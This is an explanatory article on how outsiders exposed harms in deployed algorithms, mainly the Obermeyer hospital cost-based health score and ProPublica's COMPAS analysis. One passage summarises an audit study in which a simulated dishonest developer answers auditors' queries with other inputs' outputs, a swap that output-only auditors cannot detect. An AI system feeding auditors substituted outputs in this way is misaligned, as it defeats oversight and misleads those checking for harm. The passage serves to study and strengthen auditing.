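# How outsiders uncovered harms in deployed algorithms without the developer's cooperation

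## What must an outsider have to show that an algorithm does harm?

Hospitals, courts, banks and public offices use algorithms to help decide whom to treat, detain, lend to or investigate. An algorithm here is a procedure, almost always a computer program, that turns information about a person into a score, category or recommendation. Some have harmed people in ways their makers did not notice or disclose, and outsiders often discovered the harm. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists regulators, academics, civil-society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms among these outsiders, who have worked in fields from tenant screening to child welfare. Their findings have led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and redesigned products.

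Outsiders were finding harms in algorithms before those algorithms used machine learning. In the 1960s American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer reservation system that travel agents later used to book flights on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. The agents could see the pattern for themselves, but it took federal investigations to get the explanation. The airline's president told Congress that preferential display was the reason for having the system at all. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

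### Who is involved, and what "without cooperation" means

The developer is the organisation that builds an algorithm, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions. One organisation can be both. The affected person is whoever the decision concerns, who often does not use the software. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing tools, whose developers attend to the police who use them, while the residents whose safety is at stake may want something different.

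An outsider is anyone who examines a system but is not employed, paid or directed by its developer. Independent researchers and regulators are both outsiders, but a regulator may have compulsory powers, meaning a legal power to demand documents, testimony or entry. A researcher has to buy, build or request the same things, or find them by luck.

An audit is a systematic test of a system against a stated standard, using a method that others can check. It is called "first-party" when a company examines its own product and "second-party" when a contractor does so. The meaning of "third-party" is less settled. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Raji and colleagues also apply it to nominally independent bodies that a company has hired, so they advise checking who selects and pays the auditor.

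Cooperation comes in degrees. A researcher may test a product that anyone can buy without contacting the company. A developer may ignore questions, or refuse to answer them because it considers its methods trade secrets. It may also obstruct the work by forbidding automated tests in its terms of service, closing accounts or threatening to sue. Sandvig and colleagues expected "organized and powerful corporate opposition" to audits of online platforms, particularly from guilty platforms. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) note in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* that some researchers call such work "adversarial" auditing because it goes ahead without the company's help or internal data. A deployer, such as a hospital or a court, can help where the developer does not. It holds the scores it has received, and an outsider who obtains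 them depends much less on the developer.

### Seeing outputs and seeing inside

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect the system itself, such as its code, its internal calculations or, if it learned from data, its weights (the numbers set by training). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and released the system. Some outsiders have none of these. A journalist with a file of old scores cannot submit a new case to the program, but may be able to use the file to trace what later happened to the people in it, which querying the program would not reveal.

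Even with white-box access, harm can be hard to find by reading the code. Sandvig and colleagues point out that nobody writes a line telling the program to discriminate illegally if the person is not white. Bad behaviour may appear only when the code runs on particular data. When the discussion site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did.

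Black-box testing avoids this difficulty by observing the algorithm's behaviour directly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because they can query software repeatedly, which is hardly possible with a firm's human recruiters.

The benefit of seeing inside an algorithm depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes between two groups' average outputs. They trained a second program, standing in for the auditor, to estimate each gap using between 4 and 100 queries. On a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's program was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01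 to 0.03. This smaller gain is to be expected, since the gap can be measured from the outputs alone.

In a simulation, a dishonest developer answered queries with the model's responses to other inputs. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting the swap, however many queries the auditor made. An auditor who could see all of the model's internals had an average detection score of about 0.69 (0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifiers were toy models with five inputs, so these figures will not carry over to a bank's system. But it seems likely that in real systems too, an outsider can measure an inequality from outputs alone as long as the developer does not tamper with them.

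### The parts of a finding

To show that an algorithm treats one group worse than another, an outsider needs the system's outputs, each person's group, a standard for judging whether the outputs are correct, and a comparison that rules out innocent explanations. The standard is often outcome data, meaning records of what later happened to the people scored. For tasks such as classifying photographs, it can be a known right answer.

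Suppose a landlord buys a program that flags applicants as likely to miss rent, but rents to all of them anyway. Each of two groups has 100 applicants, 20 of whom later miss rent. The invented figures below show how many people the program flagged.

| Flagged applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later missed rent | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Paid, no earlier arrears | 3 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
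| Paid, with earlier arrears | 5 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
| All applicants | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Without the flags, an outsider knows only that 20 people in each group missed rent, which is no evidence about the program. Without the groups, the outsider can work out that the program wrongly flagged 32 of 160 reliable tenants, or 20 per cent, but not that the rate was 10 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. Without the outcomes, the outsider has only the bottom row, and the landlord can reply that group B probably contains more bad payers. The outsider could not know that this reply is false here.

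The program flagged 8 of 80 reliable tenants in group A and 24 of 80 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. A reasonable reply is that more people in group B have been in arrears before, and that a sensible program takes this into account. An outsider can test this by comparing tenants with the same arrears history. Among reliable tenants with a clean record, the program flagged 5 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Among those with earlier arrears, it flagged 25 and 40 per cent. The gap is 15 points in both cases, so earlier arrears account for a quarter of the original gap. Income or some other innocent factor might account for more of it, and the outsider would have to check.

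Four measures recur in arguments about tables like this one:

- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who do not have the outcome. It is 10 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B.
- The false negative rate is the share that the program fails to flag among people who do have the outcome: 40 per cent in group A, 20 per cent in group B.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome. It is 60 per cent in group A (12 of 20) and 40 per cent in group B (16 of 40).
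- Calibration is the property that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the last condition for two groups, b and w, as P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = w) for every score s, where S is the score, R is the group, and Y is 1 if the outcome occurs. The landlord's program fails this condition because a flagged applicant in group A is more likely to miss rent than a flagged applicant in group B.

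The false positive rate is calculated among the people who paid, and the positive predictive value among the people flagged. A program can therefore do well on one and badly on the other, as the dispute over the crime-risk score COMPAS showed. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Someone has to explain why one measure matters for a given use.

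Real landlords reject some applicants, so nobody, including the algorithm's deployer, has data on whether those applicants would have paid their rent. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* calls this the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study determines whose outcomes can be observed.

Looking only at the people accepted can also mislead. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent, and most of the women it accepts have a risk near 2 per cent and most of the men near 8 per cent. The women will default less often, so it will look as though the bank held them to a stricter standard, even though it used the same cutoff for both.

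### From an unequal result to a breach of law

The landlord's table shows an unequal result but not the mechanism that produces it. The program might rely on postcodes, or the arrears records might be less accurate for group B. Outsiders can seldom identify the mechanism. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, observe that researchers without a system's training data, objective and prediction method can document disparities but can only guess at their causes. Their own data on a US health score included the inputs, the scores and the later outcomes, which they describe as a rare opportunity.

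Whether an algorithm does harm depends on what the deployer does with its output. A reliable tenant may lose a home if a landlord refuses applicants the algorithm flags, but a flag might do some good if it leads to an offer of budgeting advice. Chouldechova draws the same distinction for crime-risk scores, some of which are used to direct help to people rather than to impose stricter penalties. To show harm, an outsider who has only scores therefore also needs evidence about the decisions made with them.

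A breach of law requires more still. US law has two main doctrines of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of the same textbook, sets out how a plaintiff proves each in an employment case:

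- For disparate treatment, one common route begins with a rejected candidate who belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and saw the job stay open or go to someone outside the group. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, and the candidate must prove that the reason is a pretext.
- For disparate impact, the plaintiff starts from a disproportionate difference in selection rates. The employer may offer a business justification. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that would have served the employer's aim.

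Statistics from outside can thus carry the opening step of a disparate-impact case and rarely the whole of it. (Chouldechova's own use of "disparate impact" is looser than the lawyers' and covers any unintended disproportionate burden.)

Federal enforcement has also narrowed. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as other agencies had before it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed or weakened three protections in its equal credit rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from lawyers for two groups that sued in October over the change. An outsider who documents a harmful disparity in lending may now find that no federal agency acts on it.

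### How outsiders gather the evidence

The first sign of harm is often a complaint. Panigutti and colleagues describe how users of the travel site Booking.com noticed that it seemed to inflate low review scores, and submitted varied scores to test this. Such efforts can reveal problems that no expert was looking for, but they seldom measure them, because the participants are not a representative sample and one person's odd result can have many causes.

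A more systematic method is to analyze records. The investigator obtains past scores, links them to outcomes and computes error rates for each group. The result describes real decisions, but only for the places and years the records cover. Another method is to build a test set of cases whose right answers are known and run them through the system. This requires black-box access and a task that does not involve predicting the future.

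Investigators can test for discrimination by submitting fake applicants who differ in one trait and are otherwise as alike as possible. The US housing department pioneered this method in the 1970s. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a later experiment in which two economists answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with White-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The method detects a response to the trait, or to whatever signals it, but can miss a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another.

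Document requests rely on freedom-of-information laws, a person's right to see their own file, or disclosure in court. They can reveal instructions and internal warnings that no statistical test would detect. A regulator inspecting under compulsory powers can demand data, question staff or enter premises. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can appoint people to inspect and audit online services under the Online Safety Act. But the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, found little agreement on what a regulator should inspect or how.

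Five investigations drew on these methods, some on one and some on several.

| Case | Investigator | Source of access |
|---|---|---|
| US health score for selecting patients for extra care | Obermeyer and colleagues, academic researchers | Records of a large academic hospital that used the score |
| COMPAS, a score of defendants' risk of reoffending | Journalists at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom | Public records from Broward County, Florida |
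| Gender Shades, a test of commercial face-analysis software | Academic researchers | The companies' commercial interfaces, with photographs that the researchers assembled |
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal | Parents, lawyers, journalists and public watchdogs | Case files, document requests and official inquiries |
| Apple Card complaints | Customers, then New York's financial regulator | Customers' own credit limits, then the bank's records |

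## How did hospital records expose a health score that measured cost instead of need?

Many US hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients in them get a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to score patients and pick out likely candidates. Industry estimates cited by Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Their 2019 study examined one of the most widely used tools.

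Ideally a hospital would choose the patients whom the programme would help most. That is hard to estimate, so hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers try to predict those needs from past data. Insurance databases don't record need directly, so the developer has to choose a label, the quantity that the algorithm learns to predict. This developer chose total medical spending on the patient in the following year.

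### What the hospital held

The researchers got their data from a large academic hospital that used the score. They could see the insurance claims that went into the algorithm, the scores that came out, and the outcome it was trained to predict. They could also link each score to the patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. Although they were outsiders to the developer, three of the four had posts at teaching hospitals in Boston.

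The researchers report that they had no contact with the developer until they had finished the analysis, took no money from it and signed no confidentiality agreement that limited what they could publish. Only the ethics board of a non-profit academic health system oversaw the article. Because medical records are confidential, the researchers released their code with a synthetic dataset that imitates the real one's statistical patterns. Others can rerun the method on this dataset but cannot check the result against the real patients' records.

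The study covered insured primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. Their insurers had "risk-based" contracts with the hospital, under which the hospital bore part of the financial risk of their care. The study mainly compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as White.

The hospital's system automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctor, who saw some background information and considered whether the programme would help.

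### Same score, different health

Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20, and the question was whether their scores were high enough to reflect this. Comparing scores by race alone would not have revealed a problem. The average Black patient scored at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient at the 50th, and Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample but 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile. An outsider with only these figures might have concluded that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients.

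The researchers took each patient's score for a given year, which the algorithm had calculated from the previous year's claims. They then compared Black and White patients with the same score, first on their health that year and then on their costs. This tested whether the score was calibrated across the two groups, and it was for costs but not for health.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
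|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Spending in the year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending in the year, top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients. Yet care for the two groups cost roughly the same at every score.

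The researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, which show how severe an illness is. At any given score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier clinical research suggests that gaps of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 per cent respectively.

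The selective labels problem hardly arises here, because patients who do not get into the programme still see doctors and leave records. The programme might, however, have improved the health of the people it enrolled, making their scores look too high. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect, and enrolled patients made up only 1.3 per cent of the observations.

### Why an accurate forecast of cost was a biased forecast of need

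Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. When the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

An invented example shows how this gap gets into the score. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly costs, and hospitals spend $1,800 less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same conditions. A White patient with 4 conditions then costs $8,000 a year, while a Black patient costs that much only with 4.9 conditions (4.9 × $2,000 − $1,800 = $8,000). A perfect forecast of spending would give these two patients the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. Making the forecast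 more accurate would not help, because it predicts spending instead of need.

The developer had left race out of the algorithm's inputs, but the scores were still biased, presumably because the inputs included the previous year's costs and procedures. When a patient gets too little care one year, the algorithm predicts low costs for the next, even without data on race.

Obermeyer and colleagues call this problem label choice bias. They define it as the difference between an unobservable ideal prediction and the prediction of an algorithm trained on a recorded label. It is easy to miss with ordinary quality checks. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured quantity, and that the model would have passed too.

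The study did not settle why hospitals spent less on Black patients. Lack of insurance cannot be the reason in this sample. Poorer patients may struggle with transport, childcare or time off work, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and distrust may keep some patients away. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The spending gap also varies between patients. *Racial differences in healthcare expenditures for prevalent multimorbidity combinations in the USA* found no consistent relationship between illness and cost within racial groups, so a developer could not correct a cost forecast by adding a fixed sum for every Black patient.

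The calibration tests required only the scores, the patients' race and the later records. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate's finance committee, Obermeyer (2024) argued that buyers and regulators could therefore test such algorithms without "opening the black box" or exposing trade secrets. That seems right for detecting the disparity, but knowing the label helped the researchers explain it and try out a remedy.

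### How many more Black patients would have qualified?

The study gives two very different estimates of how much removing the bias would change the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile. The better-known estimate, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers compared a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

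The researchers also used the hospital's data to train three new algorithms in the same way and on the same kinds of inputs, again without race, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would be active that year. The researchers trained each algorithm on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

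| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. This is still far below 46.5 per cent, for several reasons:

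- The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have. A working algorithm has to forecast them from the previous year's claims, and it will miss some.
- The simulation brought in only Black patients. Sick White patients below the cutoff stayed out, though a hospital that ranked everyone by health would have admitted some of them as well.
- The starting points differ. The 17.7 per cent describes the developer's algorithm on the whole sample, and the 14.1 per cent describes the researchers' own cost predictor on a third of it.

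The 46.5 per cent figure is best read as a measure of how poorly the score matched patients' health at the cutoff. The 26.7 per cent figure is a better guide to what a new label would do for a hospital's patients. The article's abstract gives only the larger figure and describes it as the result of "remedying this disparity", so readers may mistake it for a forecast.

Later work suggests that an outsider can compare labels with far fewer records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, tested the same three labels on publicly available patient data. It reports that its method, AEquity, can identify the least biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients.

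### How much did doctors correct?

The researchers could also use the hospital's records to test a defence that a developer might offer, that the score only advises and doctors make the decision. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, and the researchers compared this share with what other rules would have produced.

If the hospital had randomly chosen the same number of patients at each score, 18.3 per cent of those enrolled would have been Black. The study reports no statistically significant difference between that and the real figure. If the hospital had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the share would have been 26.9 per cent. On these numbers, human judgement achieved about a tenth of the increase that was possible without changing anyone's score.

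The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on things the simulation left out, such as which practice a patient attended and whether their insurance was continuous. Still, enrolled patients had only 3.3 per cent of the active chronic conditions in the sample. The same number of places would have covered 7.6 per cent if the hospital had given them to the people with the worst predicted health.

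### What the developer and the regulators did

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated their tests on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The original study covered a single hospital, which might have been unusual. The developer's tests answered that doubt, and only someone with national data could have done so as quickly.

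The researchers and the developer then tried a fix. They kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84 per cent, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. This was an experiment on the developer's data, and the researchers, who were working without pay, wrote that they hoped to see the improvement in a future version of the product.

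Obermeyer told the podcast host Claudia Williams (2024), in *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer*, that the company's engineers had been glad to learn of the problem and work on it, but that the company's response later "took a turn for the worse". He blamed its lawyers and risk managers for the change. He thought fear of litigation had also discouraged other companies from admitting mistakes.

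The article in *Science* did not name the product, but the press soon did. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) cited a Washington Post report that Optum sold it. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro and reported that Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer.

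On 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, New York's superintendent of financial services and its health commissioner responded by writing to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They in effect put the burden of proof on the developer, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not" (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). They added that no health or insurance company may "produce, rely on, or promote an algorithm that has a discriminatory effect" (MLex, *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased*, 2019).

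UnitedHealth defended the product in a statement to the Star Tribune, saying the researchers had confirmed that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, as the researchers had said, but they objected to using a cost forecast to choose who gets help with their health.

New York's financial regulator later wrote general rules for insurers. Newsday reported in July 2024 that insurers must look for a less biased alternative if they find that an AI system has a disproportionate impact on a demographic group. The guidance covers about 1,960 companies, but it addresses insurance, not software that hospitals buy to manage care.

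### Is cost a legitimate aim?

UnitedHealth's defence has some merit, because a hospital that bears the financial risk of its patients' care has good reason to consider cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the developer's choice to predict cost was reasonable on its face. It was also common, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

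The researchers reply that total cost is a poor target even for a hospital that only wants to save money. Care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, so any savings come from preventing the crises that put people in hospital. Patients selected by the algorithm trained on avoidable cost accounted for 21.5 per cent of avoidable spending, against 18.7 per cent for those selected by the algorithm trained on total cost, and 21.0 per cent of them were Black, against 14.1 per cent. Obermeyer made the same point to Williams, saying that a purely profit-seeking insurer should look for people who get little care now and will need expensive treatment later, whereas forecasting total cost tends to identify people who already get plenty of care.

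This is the strongest part of the case against the cost label, because it judges the label by the developer's own aim. A plaintiff in a disparate-impact case also needs this kind of evidence at the last step, to show that a less discriminatory practice would have served the same aim. However, nobody in the study measured savings, and finding the patients with high avoidable costs does not guarantee that a programme can avoid those costs.

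A hospital with a better label might choose patients more fairly and still spend much of its budget on people who would have stayed out of hospital anyway. Crowley, Harner and colleagues (2025), in *New healthcare payment models*, used the medical categories behind Medicare's payment formula to predict hospital admissions among 553,065 older Americans. The fifth with the highest predicted use had 69 admissions per 100 people in the following year, compared with 27 per 100 overall. But 63 per cent of that top fifth were never admitted, and about half of all admissions were of people outside it.

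### Is a count of conditions a fair measure of need?

The finding also depends on how the researchers measured health, because a condition appears in the records only if someone has diagnosed it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis, caused by poor care and barriers to access, as a common fault in medical data. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) deals with a related fault, the delay before a disease appears in diagnosis codes.

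Underdiagnosis probably makes the recorded gap in health, 4.8 conditions for Black patients against 3.8 for White patients, smaller than the true gap. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, even though they were sicker, so doctors had fewer routine chances to diagnose them. I would not rely heavily on this argument alone, because Black patients also made more emergency visits, where doctors record diagnoses too.

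The laboratory results do not depend on diagnosis codes, and they point the same way, although they exist only for patients whom someone tested.

Underdiagnosis is a more serious problem for the remedy. An algorithm trained to predict recorded conditions will overlook people whose illnesses no doctor has recorded, much as a cost predictor overlooks people on whom nobody has spent money. Counting conditions also gives a mild thyroid disorder the same weight as heart failure. In *Charlson comorbidity health analytics*, Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg (2026) offer a weighted measure of 38 chronic conditions to find patients at high risk of hospital admission. The weights account for severity, but the measure still relies on someone having diagnosed the conditions.

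### Are cost labels still in use?

In his 2024 testimony, Obermeyer told senators that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", and that developers often sell cost predictors as measures of "health risk" or "health needs". He did not name the products or say how many hospitals use them. Hospitals may not know whether they use one, because the vast majority of organisations Obermeyer had worked with kept no list of their algorithms, he told Williams.

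More recent evidence is indirect, but it suggests that people still treat cost as a measure of need. Crowley and colleagues write that US providers often treat risk scores as a sign of how much care a person needs, although these scores exist to set fair payments and predict cost. Researchers are also still building cost predictors. In *Predicting high-cost healthcare users*, Berg, Hicks and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from 42,049 Norwegians to predict who would be among the most expensive quarter of patients, and they suggest using the models to target prevention and manage population health. They say openly that their models predict cost, and Norway's public system may have smaller gaps in access than the American one. They report good calibration for cost, but the US algorithm was also well calibrated for cost.

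California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) built its own score for Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes. *About RSST* says that most traditional models flag only high-cost or high-need people, while the new score also flags members who are not using services they probably need. Health plans will have to assess every member the score places in the high-risk tier, and in July 2026 DHCS told them how to submit their plans for these assessments. DHCS has also published a technical account of the algorithm. An accompanying summary, *RSST At A Glance*, says the score is meant to identify future poor health, underuse of needed care, and social risks. Outsiders can look up these targets without a hospital's help, but they would still need patients' records to check the scores against them.

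## How did public records let journalists test COMPAS, and was the score biased?

In Florida, records of a defendant's arrests, court cases and time in jail are largely public, unlike patients' records, which researchers need a hospital's consent to obtain. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica used such public records to test COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, later began trading as equivant.

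The scores could affect how long people spent locked up. In Broward County, around Fort Lauderdale, judges received them when deciding whom to release before trial, and in Wisconsin judges also saw them at sentencing. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes a Wisconsin man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail as part of a plea deal, but the judge, who had seen the man's high score for violent crime, overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Northpointe's co-founder, Tim Brennan, later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

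Few people had checked such scores independently. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 risk tools, most of which had been evaluated in only one or two US studies, frequently by the tools' own developers. Northpointe's 2009 validation study and a 2010 Florida State University study of Broward County both found similar accuracy across races. Neither study checked whether the scores tended to overestimate risk for some groups and underestimate it for others.

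### How the journalists built their data

ProPublica's journalists chose Broward County because it was a large county that used COMPAS before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. Through a public records request to the sheriff's office, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. Each had a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, and Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

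To find out what these people did next, the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, covering the period up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state, then matched the files by first name, last name and date of birth, as the Florida State researchers had done. Misspelt names and wrong dates led to some false matches, and a check of 400 random cases found an error rate of 3.75 per cent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, there would be about 270 errors among the 7,214 people covered by the main results. These errors could hardly have produced the racial gaps described below unless nearly all of them skewed the figures in the same direction.

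For most of the analysis, reoffending meant a new arrest within two years of the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. ProPublica took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, so it was testing the score against the developer's stated purpose.

### What Northpointe disclosed

Northpointe said its assessment used 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and some filled in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race, but some cover whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. On the Sunday before publication, the company gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which includes education and employment, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

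The practitioners' guide contains an equation for the score that predicts violent crime, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reproduce in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. The score goes down with a person's age and age at first arrest, and up with three subscales: history of violence, history of noncompliance, and a measure of work and education. The guide prints every weight as "w", so nobody can calculate a score from the equation.

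According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), most of the 137 COMPAS answers measure a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Many critics had assumed that all of them did. The company also says that every agency using its instruments can see the variables and the scoring process. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) points out that this access does not extend to the person being scored.

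### What the two-year results showed

ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. "Higher risk" in ProPublica's findings therefore means any score from 5 to 10.

| Two years after the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
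| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who were arrested again, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk score. The separate score for violent crime had a similar pattern and was much less reliable, since only 20 per cent of the people it rated as higher risk were later arrested for a violent offence.

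The two groups differ in age and criminal record, so ProPublica used a logistic regression to account for those differences. The model estimated how the odds of a higher-risk score changed with race, age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend. Across 6,172 defendants, the coefficient for being Black was 0.477, which means that being Black multiplied the odds of a higher-risk score by 1.61 when the other factors were equal.

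ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher-risk score. That figure applies to the reference case in its statistical model, a White man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony and has no prior offences and no new arrest. Based on the model's coefficients, he has a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher-risk score, while an otherwise identical Black man has a 25.9 per cent chance, which is 45 per cent more. The percentage difference would be smaller for people with long records, who are likely to get a higher-risk score anyway.

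### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe responded with a 37-page critique, arguing that ProPublica had ignored the difference in the two groups' reoffending rates and that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same thing for both. In ProPublica's own figures, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of White defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again.

Three criminal-justice researchers came to the same view after reanalysing 5,278 of the defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), report these rearrest rates for each of Northpointe's categories:

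| Category | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Black defendants reoffended at slightly higher rates than White defendants in the same risk category. If the score had exaggerated Black defendants' risk, their rates would have been lower.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly states that a White defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite. The claim rests on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher score multiplies the odds of reoffending. The ratio is 2.23 for White defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but White defendants start from odds low enough that those with a higher score are still slightly less likely to reoffend.

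### Why both sides' figures can be correct

ProPublica compared people with the same outcome, meaning whether they reoffended, while Northpointe compared people with the same kind of score. Two papers in the autumn of 2016 showed that a score can rarely treat groups equally on both comparisons. In one of them, Chouldechova derived the conflict from a short formula.

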